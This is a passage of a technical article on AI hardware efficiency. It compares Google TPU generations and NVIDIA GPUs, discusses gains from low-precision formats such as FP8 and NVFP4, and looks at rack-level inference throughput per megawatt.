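Slow memory limited the performance of four of the six networks. The team calculated that giving the TPU the K80's type of memory would have raised its performance per watt, excluding the host's power, to nearly 70 times the GPU's and 200 times the CPU's. The server's rated power would have increased only from 861 to about 900 watts. Google addressed the memory limit in the TPU v2, whose HBM supplied 700 gigabytes per second, up from 34 in the first TPU.

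### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

The TPU v2 was the first TPU that could train networks as well as run them. The next table adds hardware details to the efficiency figures that Jouppi and colleagues published in 2026. Those figures are again relative to the TPU v2 and use each chip's fastest format.

| TPU | Year | Array size | HBM stacks | Peak speed per rated watt | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
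| v2 | 2017 | 128 × 128 | 2 | 1 | – |
| v3 | 2018 | 128 × 128 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.8× |
| v4 | 2021 | 128 × 128 | 4 | 4.9 | 2.7× |
| v5p | 2023 | 128 × 128 | 6 | 5.2 | 1.06× |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 256 × 256 | 8 | 29.3 | 5.6× |

The v3's gain came from spreading fixed overheads over more arithmetic. It had four arrays instead of two, and each host processor was connected to eight chips instead of four. Google made both versions with a 16-nanometre process, so none of the gain came from smaller transistors.

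The v4 moved to 7 nanometres and doubled the number of arrays again. Jouppi and colleagues (2023) attribute about 40% of its improvement in performance per watt to the new process and the rest to design. If those shares apply on a logarithmic scale, the process contributed a factor of about 1.5 and design about 1.8. The design changes included switching off the clock signal to idle circuits. A new 128-megabyte on-chip memory, which reduced accesses to HBM, raised measured performance per watt by a factor of 1.24.

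The v5p has the same number and size of arrays as the v4 but is 1.67 times as fast, so the extra speed must have come from a faster clock. A faster clock usually requires a higher voltage and therefore more energy per switch. Rated power per chip rose about 1.5-fold, so speed per watt improved only slightly.

Part of Ironwood's 5.6-fold gain in peak speed per watt over the v5p comes from its FP8 circuits, which run twice as fast as its 16-bit mode. The v5p can only emulate FP8, at its 16-bit speed. At 16 bits, the gain is about 2.8-fold, because peak speed per chip rose 5.0-fold, from 459 to 2,307 TFLOP/s, while rated power per chip rose about 1.8-fold.

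Several other changes contributed to the remaining 2.8×, and Google has not published how much each was worth:

- A finer manufacturing process reduced the energy of each switch and fitted more arithmetic onto the chip.
- The larger arrays use each input 256 times instead of 128, so they need fewer reads from on-chip memory for the same arithmetic.
- Newer HBM supplies 2.6 times the v5p's bandwidth, which helps keep the arrays busy but does not raise peak speed.
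- Each package holds two compute chips, which gives more room for circuits than a single chip would.

Ironwood's immediate predecessor was Trillium, a 2024 TPU aimed mainly at inference. Ironwood delivers twice Trillium's performance per watt, according to *Ironwood*, Google's announcement of the chip. Some of the improvement since the v5p therefore came with Trillium, a year before Ironwood.

These relative figures don't show how TPUs compare with other companies' chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts Ironwood's power at roughly 600 watts per chip, which would make its 16-bit efficiency 3.8 TFLOP per joule, compared with 2.25 for NVIDIA's B200. But the B200 figure is based on rated power, so if 600 watts is Ironwood's typical power, the comparison overstates the TPU's relative efficiency.

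### Peak efficiency and measured carbon

Operational carbon emissions per operation performed fell about 3.7-fold from the TPU v5p to Ironwood. Google calculated these emissions by recording the power of machines across its TPU fleet for a month and converting the electricity to emissions at a single company-wide rate (Huang and Patterson, 2026, *AI infrastructure efficiency*). Because the rate was the same for every chip, operations performed per joule also improved about 3.7-fold.

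Unlike peak speed per rated watt, this measure is based on measured power and the operations that Google's workloads actually performed, so time spent waiting for data lowers a chip's score. It includes the host computer and the electricity for cooling, but not network equipment or racks. Emissions from manufacturing, transport and data-centre construction are counted separately, and improved 3.8-fold per operation.

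The measured gain again lies between the 16-bit and fastest-format figures, and Huang and Patterson attribute it partly to greater use of FP8. Actual power may also have risen less than rated power. Operations performed per chip rose about fivefold, in line with the increase in peak 16-bit speed, so a 3.7-fold gain per joule implies that measured power per chip rose only about 1.4-fold.

Emissions per operation can also fall without new hardware. Between October 2024 and January 2026, total emissions per operation on the TPU v5e, a cheaper chip than the v5p, fell 43% while its average utilisation rose 72%. If a chip does 1.72 times as much work with the same total emissions, its emissions per operation fall by 42%, so higher utilisation could account for nearly all of the improvement. Comparisons between TPU generations may likewise reflect how busy Google kept each chip. *Life-Cycle Emissions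 of AI Hardware* (2025), an earlier Google study, reweighted its data to balance utilisation across similar TPUs.

### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that gains from specialisation soon run out. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors. Once designers have found the good ones, further progress depends on better transistors.

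To test this, they used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much a chip should improve from its physical properties alone, such as transistor size, chip area and power. They then divided the actual improvement by the predicted one. They call the result the chip specialisation return:

**specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from physical properties**

Chips built for Bitcoin mining improved 510-fold in speed per unit of area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and specialisation contributed only about 1.7. Graphics performance on GPUs rose 13- to 16-fold, with specialisation contributing a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6. Moving from CPUs to dedicated Bitcoin chips brought an enormous one-time gain.

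Neural networks did better, with a specialisation return that rose by up to six times in a few years on the reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) that Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied. They expected the return to level off as the field matured, and projected that energy efficiency could improve by a further factor of 2.7 to 3.5 by the 5-nanometre generation, which they treated as the last. They used the TPU only to illustrate methods of specialisation and did not measure its return.

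In their 2026 paper, Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have cleared the wall, citing a 3,600-fold rise in the peak speed of a full TPU supercomputer over eight years. That increase comes from using 36 times as many chips, each about 50 times as fast at 16 bits, and from a further doubling with FP8. Rated power rose 123-fold. These figures do not answer the argument, because none of them shows how much of the gain came from better design rather than better transistors.

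Google's generation-by-generation results are stronger evidence. The v3 improved performance per watt 1.8-fold on an unchanged process, and design contributed more than half of the v4's gain. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff would also expect specialisation to bring gains in such early generations. The v5p gained almost nothing per watt. Ironwood is the best test of whether design gains have lasted, but the share of its gain that came from its new process is unpublished. If the process contributed a factor of 1.5, as the v4's did, design would account for about 1.9× at 16 bits, which would support Google's view. A larger contribution from the process would favour Fuchs and Wentzlaff.

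The dispute also depends on whether shorter number formats count as specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff include 8-bit arithmetic among their examples, so by their definition the factor of two from Ironwood's FP8 circuits is a gain from specialisation. But they expect this kind of gain to run out, because designers can remove only so many bits.

In April 2026 Google announced separate eighth-generation chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that both deliver twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood. According to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, a 9,600-chip training system runs at 121 exaFLOP/s in the 4-bit format FP4. Per chip, that is 2.7 times Ironwood's speed in the 8-bit format FP8. If halving the bits doubles the speed, the training chip is only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood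 at equal precision. If Google's twofold gain per watt also compares FP4 with FP8, the shorter format could account for all of it.

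## Nvidia's GPUs from Pascal to Rubin: gains from using fewer bits

Much of the growth in the peak speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, and of Google's newest TPUs, comes from shorter number formats. NVIDIA has shortened its formats in stages since the Pascal generation of 2016. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, has estimated how much this contributed compared with better circuits and smaller transistors.

### Dally's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

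In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) compared the peak inference speeds of NVIDIA's GPUs over ten years and found a thousandfold gain. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) added the B200, which brought the gain to 5,000-fold over 12 years. The speeds are for different number formats, and those from 2020 onward are for sparse computation.

| Chip (generation) | Year | Format used | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous row |
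|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (Kepler) | 2012 | FP32 | 3.94 | – |
| M40 (Maxwell) | 2015 | FP32 | 6.84 | 1.7× |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | FP16 | 21.2 | 3.1× |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | FP16, Tensor Cores | 125 | 5.9× |
| RTX 8000 (Turing) | 2018 | 8-bit integer | 261 | 2.1× |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 8-bit integer, sparse | 1,248 | 4.8× |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | FP8, sparse | 4,000 | 3.2× |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | FP4, sparse | 20,000 | 5.0× |

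Dally split the total into factors that multiply together. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up to 100%.

| Cause | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
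| Larger chip | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain differently, with 4× for precision, 100× for architecture and 2.5× for the process and clock speed. Its figure for precision counts only the drop from 32 bits to 8. Dally credits number formats with another factor of four, because a multiplier for shorter numbers is also much smaller and uses less energy. In both accounts, smaller transistors account for only a small part of the gain.

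Efficiency improved less than speed because newer chips also used more power. Dally put the efficiency gain from the K20X to the B200 at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, so power per chip must have risen about fourfold, from about 250 watts to the B200's rated 1,000. The 700-watt H100 would then be about 360 times as efficient as the K20X, though 1,000 times as fast. These gains assume sparsity, which helps only if a model works well with half its weights set to zero. Without it, the gains per watt fall to about 180-fold for the H100 and 625-fold for the B200.

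Matrix instructions and number formats with fewer bits make a chip faster and also reduce the energy each operation uses. Doubling a chip's size doubles the work it does but also roughly doubles its power, so the energy per operation stays about the same.

### Tensor Cores

A conventional GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and fetching the instruction and its inputs uses far more energy than the arithmetic. Tensor Cores spread this overhead over a small matrix multiplication. A single operation multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third:

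D = A × B + C

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices, A and B, and adding a third, C, takes 64 multiply-adds. Doing them one at a time would require reading 192 numbers from the registers. The matrix operation reads each of the 48 numbers in A, B and C once. Google's systolic arrays use the same principle on a larger scale.

Dally estimated the energy involved for a 45-nanometre process, with an overhead of 30 picojoules per instruction.

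| 16-bit instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total per multiply-add (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 31.5 |
| Four-element dot product | 4 | 6 | 83% | 9.0 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiplication | 64 | 110 | 21% | 2.2 |

The matrix instruction uses about 14 times less energy per multiply-add than the instruction that performs only one, close to the 12.5-fold gain in speed that Dally attributes to complex instructions. Little overhead is left to remove. Even if NVIDIA eliminated the remaining 30 picojoules, the energy per multiply-add would fall only from 2.2 to 1.7 picojoules. In the 8-bit integer version, overhead is about 16%.

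### Why shorter numbers save so much energy

As in long multiplication on paper, a multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results, so multiplying two *n*-bit integers takes *n*² one-bit products. Halving the number of bits cuts the work to a quarter. In the figures Dally takes from Horowitz, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses about 15 times as much energy as an 8-bit one, close to the 16 times expected from this rule. Addition takes one step per bit, and its energy rises about threefold from 8 to 32 bits.

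Floating-point numbers have a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. To multiply two of these numbers, a chip multiplies their mantissas and adds their exponents. The energy this takes therefore depends mostly on the length of the mantissa, including the leading 1 that the format doesn't store.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits stored | Largest value | One-bit products |
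|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 64 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

A whole chip gains less from using fewer bits than its multipliers do. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its number of bits, and Tensor Cores still add up the products in a longer format to avoid rounding errors. In Dally's account, going from 8 to 4 bits doubled the gain from number formats instead of quadrupling it.

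### From FP32 to FP8

Until the mid-2010s, developers trained neural networks mainly in FP32. The P100 could do FP16 arithmetic at twice its FP32 speed, but FP16 has a narrow range. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight would affect the model's error. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Developers avoided this by multiplying the error by a large constant before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same constant. They also kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 so that small updates could accumulate.

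BF16, which NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported since the A100, has as many exponent bits as FP32 and so almost the same range. It is less precise, but neural networks tolerate a loss of precision better than a loss of range, and BF16 usually works without the extra scaling.

FP8 has too few bits to offer both wide range and high precision, so it comes in two versions. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which suits weights and activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers). E5M2 moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent for a wider range, which can help with gradients. NVIDIA added both formats to the H100 in 2022. IEEE Spectrum reported that IBM had already used both for training on an experimental accelerator, where four chips sped up training by 10% to 100%, depending on the network.

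### How 4-bit numbers share a scale factor

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, the chip divides numbers into small blocks and stores one scale factor for each block. The scale maps the block's largest number to 6, and the chip rounds the others to the nearest FP4 value.

Suppose a block contains 0.08, −0.28, 0.46 and 1.20. Its ideal scale is 1.20 ÷ 6 = 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.4, −1.4, 2.3 and 6, which round to 0.5, −1.5, 2 and 6. Multiplying the rounded values by 0.2 gives approximations of the originals.

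| Original | Stored, scale 0.2 | Recovered | Stored, scale 0.25 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −0.28 | −1.5 | −0.30 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.46 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.20 | 6 | 1.20 | 4 | 1.00 |

MXFP4, an industry-standard format, would use the scale of 0.25 because its scales must be powers of two. Rounding the ideal scale of 0.2 up to 0.25 lowers the block's largest number from 1.20 to 1.00. NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, stores each scale in FP8 (E4M3), so it can come closer to the ideal value.

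FP8 scales have a limited range, so NVFP4 adds a second scaling factor, in FP32, for the whole matrix. This factor is (6 × 448) ÷ the matrix's largest value, where 6 and 448 are the maximum values in FP4 and E4M3. If the largest value in the matrix is 1.20, the factor is 2,240. The block containing that value has a scale of 1.20 ÷ 6 = 0.2, which the chip stores as 0.2 × 2,240 = 448. A block with a maximum of 0.3 would have a scale of 0.05, stored as 112.

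A single large number can make the rest of its block inaccurate. If 1.20 were 12, the scale would be 2, and the three smaller numbers would all round to zero. A large number affects fewer others in a smaller block, which is why NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers instead of the 32 used in MXFP4. But each block also needs an 8-bit scale, so a block of 16 takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number.

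### Training in 8 and 4 bits

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, mostly in FP8. In trials on smaller models, the training loss (the model's error in predicting text) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. DeepSeek gave a separate scale to each 128 × 128 block of weights and each strip of 128 activations.

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA compared 4-bit training with a baseline that used a similar FP8 method. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), once mainly in FP8 and once mainly in the 4-bit format NVFP4. The NVFP4 run's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 run's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end.

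| Benchmark group | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 | +0.83 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 | +0.68 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 | +2.31 |
| Coding | 59.52 | 56.67 | −2.85 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 | −0.54 |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, the scores were 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8. NVIDIA suspects the lower coding score is noise, since one of the two coding scores fell at the last checkpoint. The multilingual gain may also be noise, because NVIDIA trained only one model in each format. NVIDIA ran these tests in BF16, so they measure the effect of training in 4 bits, not of running the finished model in 4 bits.

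Training failed when NVIDIA used FP4 in every linear layer, the layers that do most of the matrix multiplication. The team needed four measures to keep it stable:

- **Some layers stay in BF16.** The first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks, containing 16% of the linear layers, did not use FP4. The last layers needed more range and precision than it offers, although a shorter test remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.
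- **Large values are spread out.** Before calculating the weight gradients, the chip multiplies groups of 16 numbers by a matrix of positive and negative ones with random sign changes, called a random Hadamard transform. With groups of four, for example, 8, 0, 0 and 0 can become 4, 4, 4 and 4. The chip transforms both inputs to the multiplication, so the effect cancels out in the result.
- **Weights use square blocks.** Training reads the weight matrix by rows in one direction and by columns in the other. With one scale for each 16 × 16 block, the rounded weights are the same both ways.
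- **Gradients round at random.** A value of 2.3 lies between 2 and 3, and normal rounding always turns it into 2. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 in 30% of cases, so the average remains 2.3 and small errors do not build up in one direction.

To test these measures, the team continued training the NVFP4 model from 3.43 trillion tokens, removing or reducing one measure at a time. Each change increased the loss. The run also kept attention, the master weights and the weight gradients in BF16 or FP32, so "4-bit training" describes most of the matrix arithmetic, not the whole calculation.

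### Larger 4-bit runs in 2026

NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to train models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that uses 55 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

A second full training run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA estimated how much 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss by switching copies of the partly trained Ultra model to BF16. It made these copies at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. This gap is smaller than in the 12-billion-parameter experiment, but the two are not directly comparable, because most of each copy's training was in 4 bits.

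The Ultra run became unstable twice. The first instability, at about 8 trillion tokens, came from BF16 rather than FP4. NVIDIA had switched the running total of the output layer's gradients from FP32 to BF16 to reduce network traffic. BF16 stores only seven mantissa bits, so it loses any addition smaller than a few thousandths of the total, and the small contributions from two auxiliary parts of the model disappeared. Training recovered when NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and used FP32 again.

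NVIDIA did not find the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so the 4-bit arithmetic in use at that point is an unlikely cause. This does not rule out damage from the trillions of tokens the model had already processed in 4 bits. Reducing the size of the weight updates earlier than planned kept the run stable, and NVIDIA settled on a total of 20 trillion tokens.

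Other groups also use FP4. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that DeepSeek-V4's published weights use FP4 for the expert layers, only some of which process each token, and FP8 for attention. However, a model does not have to be trained in FP4 arithmetic for its weights to be published in FP4. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tests an FP4 training method that compensates for errors in the 9% of channels with the most troublesome values, but on only 60 billion tokens.

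FP4 has a clearer advantage in inference. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a 120-billion-parameter model produced 2.43 times as much output in NVFP4 as in BF16 on a simulated agent workload, while serving each user at an interactive speed. Across 36 benchmarks, it kept a median of 99.62% of its BF16 accuracy. NVIDIA's GB200 has four times the peak arithmetic throughput in FP4 as in BF16, so the measured output ratio was about 60% of the theoretical one. If the chip drew similar power in both formats, output per joule also rose about 2.4-fold.

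### When fewer bits stop paying

A shorter format helps training only if its extra speed outweighs the drop in quality. One measure of that drop is how many more tokens the model needs to catch up. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both 4-bit formats. After 1 trillion tokens, the model's loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so it would have to run 1.36 times as fast to break even. NVIDIA's chips run both formats at the same speed.

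The same reasoning gives a rough comparison of NVFP4 with FP8. On a GB200, FP4 runs four times as fast as BF16 and FP8 twice as fast. The 12-billion-parameter model kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16 in the NVFP4 run and about 5% in the FP8 run. If all layers take equally long in BF16 and run at peak speed, the times relative to a BF16 run are:

NVFP4: 0.84 ÷ 4 + 0.16 = 0.37

FP8: 0.95 ÷ 2 + 0.05 = 0.525

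NVFP4 is then 1.4 times as fast as FP8, not twice as fast. On the newer GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, NVFP4 is 1.75 times as fast as FP8.

If making up each percentage point of extra loss takes 36% more tokens, as in the smaller experiment, making up the final gap of 1.5% would take nearly 60% more. That would cancel NVFP4's advantage on a GB200 and leave only a small one on a GB300. A gap of 0.4%, as in the Ultra tests, would take about 13% more tokens to make up, and NVFP4 would clearly be worth using. The experiment did not measure speed or energy, so these are estimates. NVIDIA also found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training removes much of the gap.

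*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general rule, fitted to 465 training runs with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Training with fewer bits has the same effect on loss as using a smaller model. If the weights, activations and attention cache all use *P* bits and are equally sensitive to rounding, a model with *N* parameters performs like one with

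**effective parameters = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³**

where γ measures that sensitivity. The compute cost is proportional to *N* × *P*, so halving the bits pays for twice as many parameters. The next table assumes γ = 4 and a fixed budget and number of tokens, with model sizes relative to the 16-bit model.

| Bits | Affordable size | Effective share | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
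| 8 | 2 | 65% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 6% | 0.49 |

In this example, 8 bits is the best of the four choices, and the model's effective size halves when precision drops from 4 bits to 2. Kumar and colleagues' fit put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits. Their experiments used simpler rounding than NVFP4 does, and better methods lower γ, which moves the best choice toward fewer bits. But for any value of γ, cutting bits eventually reduces the effective share faster than it increases the possible model size.

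### Are these one-time gains?

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision AI, argues that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. He thinks their performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features NVIDIA could add only once, including Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. His earlier research on inference found that 4 bits usually gives the best accuracy for a given amount of memory. He argues that further changes to the format can only trade memory use against speed, and that adding arithmetic units is pointless if memory cannot supply them with data.

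Dally's breakdown supports much of this. The gains from complex instructions and sparsity did not change between his two talks. The B200's fivefold gain over the H100 came from halving the bits (2×), a larger chip (2×) and a better process (1.2×). Of these, NVIDIA can repeat only the process improvement many times without using more power or fewer bits.

Compute per watt still seems to be improving, though more slowly, so "no longer improve" is too strong. With the format fixed at 16 bits, efficiency grew by about 1.31× a year from the A100 to the B200. In the 100-megawatt comparison at the start, Rubin delivers about 2.8 times the H100's BF16 output for the same site power, or roughly 1.3× a year over four years.

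NVIDIA has also kept gaining from FP4 since introducing it, by giving it more of the chip. FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. In a specification from before Rubin's launch, SemiAnalysis lists the chip at 50,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP4, about 12 times the BF16 rate implied by NVIDIA's figures for the 100-megawatt site. A format can therefore provide gains over several generations, although each increase in speed makes it harder for memory to keep up.

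Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic, and inference often uses less than 10%. Developers had also barely begun to train in FP4, and the models available at the time had been trained on older hardware. The two discussed their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu the performance that better software could recover.

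Fu's argument shows that AI can keep improving on existing chips, but it does not refute the claim about one-time gains. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply output by five at most, and developers could do it only once. If the low utilisation comes mainly from waiting for memory, as Dettmers's argument implies, software will recover only part of that fivefold gain. The Ultra run supports Fu on FP4, however, since it used 4-bit training at a large scale within six months of his reply.

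In 2024 Dally expected about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. NVIDIA had built a small test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt in a 4-bit format, compared with about 9 for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. But it did so at a very low voltage, which limits speed, and with half of its input values set to zero. A product that had to run fast and power its own high-bandwidth memory would be less efficient.

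Dettmers made an exception for the design of whole racks, where he still saw room for important improvements. He expected those to run out in 2026 or 2027.

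## Nvidia's GB300 and Vera Rubin racks: output per megawatt

NVIDIA's recent efficiency claims are mostly about whole racks. The GB300 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip network. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 Rubin GPUs the same way. NVIDIA compares the two by the tokens they generate per second per megawatt of power. One token per second per megawatt is one token per megajoule, so a rack that generates 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt uses 10 joules per token.

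### Why memory limits text generation

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens together, so the chips reuse each weight many times. They also store intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so they don't have to repeat that work later. In the second stage, called decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips must reread the weights and the user's KV cache for each token.

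Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 NVL72, the rack that preceded the GB300. Stored in 4 bits, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory supplies 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.868 milliseconds

The arithmetic for one user's next token takes about 0.0003 milliseconds, so a rack serving a single user would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

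Operators therefore use batching. The chips read the weights once and use them to generate the next token for many users. Each user's KV cache still needs a separate read, which takes about 0.0005 milliseconds for a conversation of 8,500 tokens. With *B* users, a step takes

**0.868 + 0.0005 × *B* milliseconds**

and generates *B* tokens. The next table compares two batch sizes, assuming that the rack draws a constant 120 kilowatts.

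| | 10 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 0.873 ms | 1.118 ms |
| Speed for each user | 1,145 tokens/s | 894 tokens/s |
| Energy per step | 104.8 J | 134.2 J |
| Energy per token | 10.5 J | 0.27 J |

The larger batch uses 1/39 as much energy per token and slows each user's output by only 22%. A lightly loaded rack would draw somewhat less than 120 kilowatts, which would narrow the difference in energy per token.

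These are ideal speeds for decoding alone. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, it found that the chips reached about 30% of their rated bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per step to communication and other delays. With both corrections, the energy per token rises to about 95 joules for 10 users and 2.1 joules for 500 users.

Batching does not reduce the work of reading KV caches, because each user has a different one. Long conversations therefore lower throughput. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Part of that drop comes from the extra prefill. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor with faster memory, describes a similar problem in reasoning models, whose long outputs lower utilisation and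 raise the energy per answer.

### Why 72 connected chips help

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, or 3%, for each token. This saves arithmetic, but different tokens need different experts, so the chips must still read nearly all the weights for a large batch. Each expert processes only a small part of that batch, so a mixture-of-experts model needs many more simultaneous users than an ordinary model to get as much use out of each weight it reads.

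A fast network lets more chips serve a shared pool of users. Suppose 72 GB200 chips serve 720 users of Kimi K2.6, also a mixture-of-experts model, but are split into nine separate groups of eight, the size of an ordinary server. Each group needs its own copy of the weights, and each read of that copy serves only 80 users. Eight chips have a ninth of the rack's bandwidth, so reading the weights takes 7.8 milliseconds, and no user can receive more than 128 tokens per second without further optimizations.

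If one network connects all 72 chips, each chip can hold different experts, and the rack needs only one copy of the weights. Reading that copy once takes 0.868 milliseconds and serves all 720 users. Removing the other eight copies also frees 4 terabytes of memory for KV caches. But the chips must send every token to its experts and collect the results in each layer, so the network must be fast.

The racks do not outperform ordinary servers on every model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that B200 and B300 servers did more work per dollar on MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters. The software that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck on the racks, which also lacked well-tuned code for spreading this model's experts across many chips.

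### Speed versus throughput

A provider that promises users a certain speed has a fixed time for each step. Reading the weights uses part of that time, leaving the rest for reading the users' KV caches. As the promised speed approaches the rack's limit, the batch shrinks towards zero and the energy per token rises steeply.

A faster rack reaches this limit later, so the ratio between two racks depends heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.8 times that of Blackwell Ultra. The next table applies the step-time formula to the GB200 rack and to a hypothetical rack with 2.8 times the bandwidth and the same power.

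| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Users on GB200 rack | Users on faster rack | Ratio of output per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6,264 | 20,664 | 3.3× |
| 500 | 2,264 | 9,464 | 4.2× |
| 1,000 | 264 | 3,864 | 15× |
| 1,100 | 82 | 3,355 | 41× |

The hardware difference is the same in every row. Above 1,152 tokens per second, the GB200 rack cannot serve any users, so the ratio has no upper limit. Real racks reach their limits at much lower speeds, but their curves fall in a similar way.

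Ibarra and colleagues examined the cloud company CoreWeave's measurements of a pre-production Vera Rubin rack. The rack ran DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, in NVFP4, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. They compared the rack with Blackwell racks in InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis updates continuously, and with CoreWeave's own baseline, a GB200 running software from 2025.

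| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin relative to GB300, July 2026 software | Rubin relative to GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2× | Under 3× at low speeds |
| 150 | Between 2× and 4× | About 10× |
| 200 | About 4× | About 6× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 cannot reach this speed |
| 350 | GB300 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

At 300 tokens per second, Rubin generated 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, 5.4 times as many as the GB300. That is 10.4 joules per token for Rubin and about 56 for the GB300. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the gap to the GB300 running at the last, barely usable point on its curve. NVIDIA highlighted a 10× advantage at 150 tokens per second in its chart, but that figure depends on comparing Rubin with a GB300 running year-old software.

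### The 50×, 30× and millionfold claims

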